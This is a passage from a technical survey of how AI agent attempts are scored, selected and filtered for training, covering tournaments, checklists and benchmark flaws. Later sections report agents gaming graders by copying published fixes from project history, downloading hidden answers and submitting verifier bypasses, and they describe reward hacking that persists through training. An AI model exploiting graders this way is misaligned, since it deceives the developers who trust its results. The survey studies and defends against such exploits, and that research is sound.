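This changes the result of the experiment with GPT-5.5, whose public interface doesn't provide token probabilities. GPT-5.5 analyzed each pair and printed scores from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the analysis and supplied expected scores. The fourth column below adds half of the ties to the accuracy of the printed scores.

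| Repeats | Printed score | Ties | Printed score, ties split | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

With ties split evenly, the printed scores do at least as well as the expected scores. The expected scores' apparent gain of 5.2 points with one repeat comes from how the comparison counts ties. But different models produce the two kinds of score, so the finer scale could be making up for a weaker scorer.

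Results for Gemini alone also suggest that ties matter a lot. The team divided the average score gap between right and wrong attempts by its standard deviation. Using the probabilities of twenty levels instead of one raised this ratio from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, that would add about 0.7 points to accuracy, but the reported accuracy rose by 4.4 points, from 73.1% to 77.5%. Fewer ties could explain most of the difference. Expected scores clearly help with some pairs, such as the two database attempts, but the evidence that they rank much better overall is weak.

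A developer can also break ties by adding criteria. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a search that scores unfinished attempts against a shared list of criteria. When some attempts tie, a model writes more criteria for them and scores them again.

### A tournament with fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a tournament in three steps:

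1. **Ring pass.** They arrange the attempts in a random circle and compare each one with the next, which takes 20 comparisons. Each attempt appears once in the first position in the prompt and once in the second, to offset any preference the model has for one position.
2. **Choice of pivots.** The attempts with the best average results become pivots, the opponents that all the others will face. With three pivots, this step needs no new comparisons.
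3. **Pivot rounds.** Each of the other 17 attempts meets each pivot, for 51 comparisons, and the pivots meet each other, for three more.

The total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74. The published algorithm skips pairs already compared in the ring, which reduces the total to between 68 and 70.

Each comparison gives attempt $i$ a partial win over attempt $j$,

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}},$$

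with scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Attempt $j$ gets the rest, and the attempt with the highest average is the final choice. Since two scores can differ by at most 1, no win is worth more than 0.73. The curve is almost straight over that range, so the average mostly reflects how far an attempt outscores its opponents rather than how many of them it beats.

This can put a good attempt at a disadvantage if it doesn't become a pivot, because averaging corrects for the number of opponents but not for their strength. Suppose one attempt scores 0.9, three score 0.8 and sixteen score 0.4, whoever they face. If the best attempt lands between two of the 0.8 attempts in the ring, its average margin is only 0.1, and the three 0.8 attempts can become the pivots. If they do, the best attempt meets only pivots and averages about 0.52, while each pivot also meets the sixteen weak attempts and averages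 about 0.58. One of the pivots wins the tournament, even though the best attempt beat all three.

In practice the loss seems small. The team tested the tournament on 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task.

| Method | Total comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

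Comparing every pair of trajectories solves only one or two more of the benchmark's 89 tasks than using a single pivot, and it takes five times as much compute. Each comparison takes 24 evaluations, eight for each of three criteria, and the model has to read two long trajectories for each evaluation.

### Results and ceilings

For their main results, Kwok and colleagues used far fewer attempts. On Terminal-Bench they chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified they chose among three attempts, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

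| Benchmark | Average attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect choice | Recovered headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The Terminal-Bench gain is only three tasks, but it is notable that an older, cheaper model could improve on GPT-5.5's own results. The SWE-bench gain looks smaller when compared with always taking Claude Opus 4.5's patch. That model alone solved 76.8%, so a developer who did this would lose only 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, and would avoid two agent runs and all the judging.

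The tournament contributes little here because the ring already contains every pair when there are three attempts, and five attempts make only ten pairs.

The team also tested two other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. Selecting among attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.4%, compared with 74.7% for one attempt by the same model. Selecting among attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.2%, but the published comparison is with single attempts by Claude and Gemini models, so it doesn't show how much selection added. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

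### Do the scores track progress?

Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to monitor an agent while it works. They score the trajectory up to each step and calculate the rank correlation between the score and the step number. If the score rises at every step, the correlation is 1. On Terminal-Bench, the correlation averaged 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. They conclude that the score is a calibrated estimate of progress.

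However, the scores rose almost as regularly in failed runs as in successful ones, and a useful progress score should stop rising when an agent goes wrong. The model's scores may partly reflect the amount of work in the record. A score equal to the step number would have a correlation of 1 in every run but would not distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

Rank correlation also ignores how high the score gets. A run that climbs from 0.2 to 0.3 can have the same correlation as one that climbs from 0.2 to 0.9, even though the score itself could distinguish them. In one published example, an agent installed a large, unnecessary package that filled the disk, and its score stayed low while a successful run's score rose. To show that the score works as a warning, researchers would need to stop runs that fall below a chosen level and count how many would have failed and how many would have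 succeeded.

Using the score as a training reward cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy on mathematics problems by about 10%. The team didn't test the score as a reward for agents that work over many turns.

### A checklist for each issue

A judge can also miss a fault because it doesn't know the code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write a checklist for the issue. The items cover the location and size of the edit, the requirements in the issue, signs of cheating such as weakened tests, and behavior at run time. GPT-5 then marks each item as met or unmet. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets, as with rubrics for research reports.

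GPT-5 receives the issue, the checklist and the patch, but not the trajectory. Raghavendra and colleagues left it out because R2E-Gym had suggested that an agent's reasoning can mislead a verifier.

They compared several ways of choosing among 16 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
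| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist recovers 63% of the headroom for Qwen3-32B and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. When Claude wrote it from the issue without access to the repository, the scores fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. That drop would leave the checklist slightly behind a judge without one for Qwen3-32B, so its advantage for that agent depends on Claude reading the code. The checklist keeps most of its advantage for Qwen3-Coder.

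The model that writes the checklist matters more than the one that marks patches against it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, checklists written by Qwen3-32B gave a score of about 43%, while using GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5 for marking lowered the score only from 54.2% to 52.6%. Writing a checklist and marking 16 patches cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for the generated tests.

Specific checklist items are easier to mark, but they can reject valid fixes. One item required the patch to add a `visit_Compare` method to a particular class, so a correct patch that solved the problem elsewhere would fail it. Even the developers' own patches met only 82% of Claude's checklist items by weight on average, and they lost points most often on the location and size of the edit.

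A low score can also reveal a real weakness that the hidden tests miss. In one Matplotlib issue, the program crashed because an object called the renderer was missing. Qwen3-32B's patch avoided the crash and passed the tests by returning an empty bounding box whenever the renderer was missing, but it scored low on the checklist. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist objections as useful, such as a missed root cause or edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so human reviewers might have reached different figures.

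### Comparing several attempts without reading everything

Comparing long trajectories in pairs takes a lot of compute. Recursive tournament voting, a method for coding agents, first turns each attempt into a short structured summary of its ideas, progress and failures. A model then compares the summaries in small groups and advances the winners until one attempt remains.

With groups of two, 16 attempts need only 15 comparisons. But an attempt that loses once is eliminated, whereas in a pivot tournament it can recover. If only one of the 16 is correct and the model favors it in 80% of comparisons, that attempt wins all four rounds about 41% of the time. The result also depends on which details the summaries keep. For the database query, a summary might include the agent's comparison of the outputs but omit that one of them came from an altered copy.

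*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) keeps the full trajectories and gives an agent tools to look up the parts it needs. Combining evidence from several attempts this way takes no more compute than one agent run. The method did better on average than existing ways of combining attempts across six search and research benchmarks.

A judge can also compare all the candidates at once. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) tested different ways of checking and merging attempts, and these list-wise methods performed best. They don't need a tournament, but all the candidates have to fit into one prompt.

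### Choosing at each step or at the end

A judge can compare several possible actions at each step and let the agent carry out the best one, instead of choosing among finished attempts. When Kwok and colleagues tried this with their expected score, going from one proposed action per step to nine raised an agent's success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on τ-bench and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

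*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and three Qwen3.5 agents of different sizes. The table shows results averaged over the three agents.

| Benchmark | No selection | Best of 3 actions at each step | Best of 3 whole attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (search) | 35.5 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| DeepSearchQA (search) | 65.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
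| SWE-Bench Pro (repair) | 34.1 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 27.1 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Doc2Repo (new repositories) | 32.5 | 39.7 | 34.5 |
| NL2Repo (new repositories) | 15.8 | 19.1 | 16.2 |

Choosing between whole attempts worked better for search and repair, with all three agents. A judge can't easily predict which search query will find the right page, but it can compare the answers and evidence at the end. Choosing at each step worked better for building repositories from scratch. Three complete attempts at a repository may each get different parts right, and choosing one of them means accepting all its faults. Choosing at each step can correct the agent as it works.

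The judge was also much stronger than the smaller agents, so choosing more often gave it more chances to guide them. On Doc2Repo, choosing at each step beat choosing among complete attempts by 6.1 points for the smallest agent and 9.6 for the middle one, but the two methods tied for the largest. With stepwise selection, the agent carries out only one of the proposed actions, so an airline agent could use it on a real booking, whereas three complete attempts would require three copies of the database.

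Both selection methods fail when none of the proposals is good. Sun and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite the agent's reasoning and action whenever it judged the proposed action unproductive. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the rewriter and the largest Qwen agent, the scores were 47.4% on BrowseComp, 45.7% on Terminal-Bench and 46.3% on Doc2Repo, between 0.8 and 2.6 points higher than the better of the two selection methods. A 35-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task scored higher still, at 48.1%, 48.3% and 48.9% respectively.

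They then used the corrected attempts for rejection fine-tuning. An agent trained on successful attempts with corrections scored 2.2 to 2.6 points higher on these three benchmarks than one trained on its own successes, with neither receiving help during the test. The corrections came from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's revisions, so part of the gain probably comes from that stronger model's knowledge.

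## When the filter keeps bad trajectories or discards good ones

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones. If 50 of 100 attempts are good, it accepts 45 good and 5 bad, so 90% of the training set is good. If only 10 are good, it accepts 9 good and 9 bad, so half of the training set is bad.

Let $p$ be the share of good attempts, $a$ the acceptance rate for good attempts and $f$ the acceptance rate for bad ones. Then

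$$\frac{\text{good attempts accepted}}{\text{bad attempts accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{f}.$$

Here $a/f$ is 9, so filtering turns 1:1 odds of a good attempt into 9:1, but 1:9 odds into only 1:1. Hard tasks therefore need a stricter verifier than easy ones. If 10 of 100 attempts are good, accepting all 10 would raise the good share of the training set only from 50% to 53%. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of the bad attempts.

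Even when few attempts pass the filter, many of those that do can be bad. In SWE-Gym, 8% of the recorded attempts passed. If the tests had accepted 90% of the good attempts and only 2% of the bad ones, almost a quarter of the accepted attempts would have been bad.

### Which error does more harm

In rejection fine-tuning, accepting a bad trajectory usually does more harm than discarding a good one, as Lù and colleagues argued for web agents. The model may still learn something useful from a bad trajectory, since Slinko and colleagues got most of the benefit of fine-tuning by training on failed attempts alone. Training on a trajectory that succeeds by cheating is probably worse than training on one that fails without cheating, because the cheat demonstrates a complete strategy that could work on other tasks.

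Both errors affect preference pairs. The table shows what happens if a developer pairs accepted attempts with rejected ones at random, using the verifier above and tasks of equal difficulty.

| Pair | 10% of attempts good | 50% of attempts good |
|---|---|---|
| Good preferred to bad | 49.4% | 81% |
| Bad preferred to another bad | 49.4% | 9% |
| Good preferred to another good | 0.6% | 9% |
| Bad preferred to good | 0.6% | 1% |

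Reversed pairs, in which a bad attempt passed and a good one failed, are rare. On hard tasks, the larger problem is pairs in which both attempts are bad but one passed. The update then reinforces whatever made the verifier accept that attempt.

Candidate selection can tolerate some false rejections. If a task has three good attempts and the verifier rejects each independently 10% of the time, it rejects all three only once in a thousand tasks. But a test that accepts only one particular implementation can reject all three. False acceptances do more damage, since the user gets a broken program if a single bad patch receives the top score.

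### Correct solutions that the tests reject

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved these tasks in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), the tests rejected solutions that worked. Three experts had already screened every task in 2024 to prevent this.

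Tests can reject correct work when they require details that the issue doesn't mention. For example, a hidden test for the leap-day bug might call a helper function by the name the developers chose, so an agent that repaired the parser without a function of that name would fail.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that were difficult for its model. Even if the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark, leaving 418 without this fault. *Marathoner* lists a score of 91.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, which is 459 tasks, so that model must have passed at least 41 of the faulty ones. It may have written solutions that happened to satisfy the tests. It may also have memorized the original solutions, since OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce developers' fixes.

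OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. That would be about 220 of the 731 tasks that NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* counts in the public part. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks are too strict while others are vague or misleading, so the estimate isn't a false-rejection rate.

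Some comparisons in the earlier cases still hold despite these faults, because faulty tests often affect both scores similarly when two training methods use the same model and benchmark. The faults matter more for small differences and for recovered headroom. If the hidden tests reject a correct patch, a verifier that picks it gets no credit, and the verifier's measured ceiling is also too low.

Training sets built from issues and developers' tests can have the same faults. Overly strict tests can also increase the share of cheating in the accepted data. Suppose that, of 100 attempts at a task, 40 solve it honestly and 5 copy the published fix. A sound test accepts all 45, and 11% of them are copies. A test that accepts only the developers' version might accept 2 of the honest solutions and all 5 copies, which would raise the share of copies to 71%.

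Checking a verifier against known solutions helps, but it doesn't reveal whether the verifier rejects other correct solutions. In *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark of system repairs, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) confirm that a reference fix passes each task and that doing nothing fails. A test that accepts only the reference fix would meet both conditions. A weak test that accepts many wrong repairs would also meet them, so they also have agents try to cheat on every task.

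### Passes that agents didn't earn

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks. They distinguish unearned passes in which the agent exploited the verifier from those in which the verifier was merely weak. They count a pass as a violation only if there is evidence that a concrete way around the evaluation existed, that the agent knowingly used it, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to.

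In one violation, an agent retrieved the published version of the file it was supposed to write and reproduced details from it. In a separate case, a weak verifier accepted seven working tests that an agent had put in a new file, although the task required an existing one. Nothing suggested that the agent had tried to deceive the verifier. The first case calls for blocking access to the published file, and the second for a better check.

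The table shows confirmed violations on SWE-bench Pro. A task counts if any of the model's passing attempts contained a violation, so the share of passing attempts with violations may be lower.

| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% |
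| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most violations, the agent found the original fix in the project's stored history. Violation rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at most 12.8%. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the latest models are more honest, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the project history or the internet. The latest models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the change in Claude's violation rate. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was still 66.7%.

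Confirmed violations tripled from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 on tasks that both models had passed. This is a warning for anyone who trains a small model on a stronger model's successes, because a higher pass rate normally makes a model look like a better teacher.

Language models assign the labels, with a second model challenging the first one's verdict. Two of the paper's authors checked 39 trajectories by hand and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, because the labels were so unevenly distributed that chance alone would produce about 83% agreement. The models matched all 31 cases where the two people agreed on the full three-way label, which is encouraging but leaves out the eight cases that people found hardest.

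### Exploits that the verifier caught

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the verifiers resisted exploits better. They built 20 very long software tasks and ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each, for 1,300 runs. A language model helped them give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took an action that looked like an exploit. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the verifier, but none of these runs passed.

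Before release, an agent searched each task for ways to cheat, and the team fixed the weaknesses it found. The team also restricted network access on some tasks and checked submissions in several ways, such as comparing their behavior with that of an existing program. Models varied greatly in how often they cheated. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%.

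The verifiers may still have accepted some exploits, even though 132 were caught. Desai and colleagues could count only exploits that left a trace in the trajectory or triggered a check, and they call their rates lower bounds. Even a few undetected exploits would matter on hard tasks. If an agent solves 10% of tasks honestly and attempts a bypass in another 10%, a verifier that misses one bypass in five produces a training set in which one trajectory in six used a bypass.

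### What an auditor needs to see

In a small test, a model did poorly at detecting cheating from agents' trajectories. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gave the model the task, the agent's trajectory and the final result, and asked whether the agent had cheated. On 40 trajectories from 26 tasks, the model's accuracy averaged 36.4% over three trials. Its majority verdicts missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as cheating.

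The judge did worse than guessing, so missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. It may have used a different definition of cheating from the human annotators, who also counted failed attempts. The sample size is also unclear, because no split of 40 trajectories into exploits and honest runs produces both error rates, although 40 of each would. The test is a good reason to distrust an unchecked judge, but it's too small to show how well judges perform in general.

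A trajectory leaves out important facts. Suppose an agent edits a file that it believes the grader will read. Only the grader's code shows whether that file matters, and only the record of the grading run shows whether the edit affected the verdict. The task's configuration shows whether the agent should have had access to the file. Zheng and colleagues' annotators used all of these sources to settle their labels.

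The submitted artifact alone can be equally uninformative. In one task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One wrote a program that matched them, while another downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received full reward, and only a record of how each agent produced its file could distinguish them. A search agent that copies an answer from a quiz page creates the same problem.

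BenchShield records what the agent accessed, which files reached the grader and where the reward came from. Specialized language-model auditors then examine the parts that need interpretation. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 runs: 34 reference solutions, 50 honest runs on tasks with a known weakness, and 60 replayed exploits. It gave a verdict on 126 runs, and 121 (96%) were correct. If the 18 abstentions count as failures, accuracy is 84%. It certified none of the exploits as clean, but wrongly flagged three of the honest runs.

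The 96% and the 36.4% come from different samples, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of the extra records. A different experiment also suggests that richer evidence makes judges more consistent. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but not the score on hidden data. Two judges, who received both scores and records of file access and calls to the scoring program, agreed on 93.6% of runs. They could still both be wrong, but the hidden score gives them something concrete to check. In regression tasks, every run that the judges labelled as cheating did worse on the hidden data, usually by a wide margin.

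In the human-labelled exploits that Zheng and colleagues collected, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. Auditing only the first steps or the final answer would therefore miss much of the exploitation. A full BenchShield audit costs $5 to $10 per run, or $25,000 to $50,000 for 5,000 accepted trajectories, whereas the critic that Slinko and colleagues used costs about 13 cents per trajectory. BenchShield's automatic checks need no language model, so a developer could run them on every trajectory and reserve the full audit for suspicious cases and a random sample.

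### Is removing bad trajectories enough?

In about 47 of the SWE-Marathon runs, the agent took an action that looked like an exploit but did not submit a clear bypass. If such an agent abandons the shortcut and solves the task honestly, its pass is legitimate, but rejection fine-tuning still trains the model on the abandoned shortcut unless a loss mask excludes it.

Training can pass on undesired behavior even when no accepted answer cheats. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner instructed a model to cheat, removed every answer that did, and trained the model on the remaining honest answers without the instruction. The trained model cheated more often. They attribute this to the reasoning in the honest answers, which was still unusually focused on ways of cheating. Another possibility is that the instruction left subtler traces in the answers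 that neither an outcome check nor a reader would detect. Developers don't normally tell agents to cheat when they collect training data, so the effect may be weaker in practice. The finding still suggests that developers should check the reasoning they train on as well as the outcome.

An imperfect filter can also let exploits become more common over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts use an exploit that always passes, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Exploits then make up 21% of the accepted trajectories. If the next model reproduces that mixture and its honest success rate doesn't change, exploits make up 57% of the accepted trajectories in the second round and 87% in the third. A filter that catches 80% of exploits lowers their acceptance rate to 20%, the same as for honest attempts, so their share stays at 5%. The share falls only if the filter accepts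 exploits at a lower rate than honest attempts, which is harder on more difficult tasks because fewer honest attempts pass.

It is therefore safer to remove the opportunity to exploit the grader before collecting trajectories. From the exploits they collected, Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the grader in a separate environment would protect 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for four of their seven categories of weakness. It would not help with graders that treat a crash as a pass or accept work that doesn't meet the task's purpose.

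Repairs also need testing with new attempts. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which an early repair blocked the recorded way of reaching a protected test but left another copy of the test in the environment. Replaying the original exploit failed, but one of seven new attempts read the other copy. After the team removed that copy, none of the new attempts reached the protected material.

Closing a loophole can leave very little training data. In another task, three models had passed by downloading a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. After the team blocked network access, only one of nine new attempts passed, so the task was much harder than the original passes had made it look.

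### More candidates can make selection worse

In 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that sampling more attempts can't make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Suppose an agent solves a hard task 2% of the time, and the verifier from the start of this section checks its patches. With one attempt, the user receives a correct patch 1.8% of the time, a wrong one 9.8% of the time, and no patch the rest of the time. If the agent keeps trying until a patch passes, the user always receives one, but it's wrong 84% of the time. Whether this is better than a single attempt depends on how much harm a wrong patch does.

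When a verifier gives scores, additional candidates can even reduce the success rate. Suppose half of all attempts are right and score 0.8, 49% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but fool the verifier into giving them 0.95. The chance of selecting a right attempt from $k$ candidates is the chance that none of them fools the verifier, minus the chance that all of them are ordinary wrong attempts:

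$$P(\text{right}) = 0.99^k - 0.49^k.$$

| Candidates | Average score of the selected attempt | Selected attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.86 | 61% |

The first few candidates help because they usually include a correct attempt. After that, extra candidates mainly raise the chance of finding a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. The score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score wouldn't notice that the selected candidates are getting worse.

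Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, observed this with simulated robots. A control model proposed several short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicted their effects and chose one. The team added errors to the verifier's predictions, then rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator. On an apple-placing task, the verifier's average score rose as the number of candidates went from 5 to 50, while the accurate score fell. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, the success rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75.

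These tasks were chosen to illustrate the problem, and each figure comes from only ten episodes. Across all 60 tasks, more candidates helped slightly even with the faulty verifiers. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the gain from a perfect verifier, which reached 49.8%. The faulty verifiers did less to reduce rule violations, lowering the rate from 10.3% to 9.1%, while the perfect verifier lowered it to 4.5%.

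The mechanism should also apply to software and search agents, but the numbers probably won't. The robot chose new movements every five control steps, up to 40 times per episode, so small errors could accumulate over many choices. A software agent usually chooses only once, among finished patches. The errors also differ, because the team added random noise or changed the simulated physics, whereas a patch verifier may repeatedly favor the same kind of mistake, such as a wrong fix with a confident summary.

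With fewer candidates, software agents have shown signs of the same problem, both with the selection method that TRAE abandoned and with the SWE-RM verifiers trained on the least data. For search agents, the risk is probably greatest when a judge rewards persuasive explanations, because each additional search may produce a more persuasive wrong answer.

Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the one with the top score. With 75 candidates and one type of verifier error, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The best amount of randomness depended on the type of error, so a developer would have to tune it on tasks whose outcomes can be measured reliably. The developer can use the same tasks to decide how many candidates to sample, adding more until the actual success rate stops rising.
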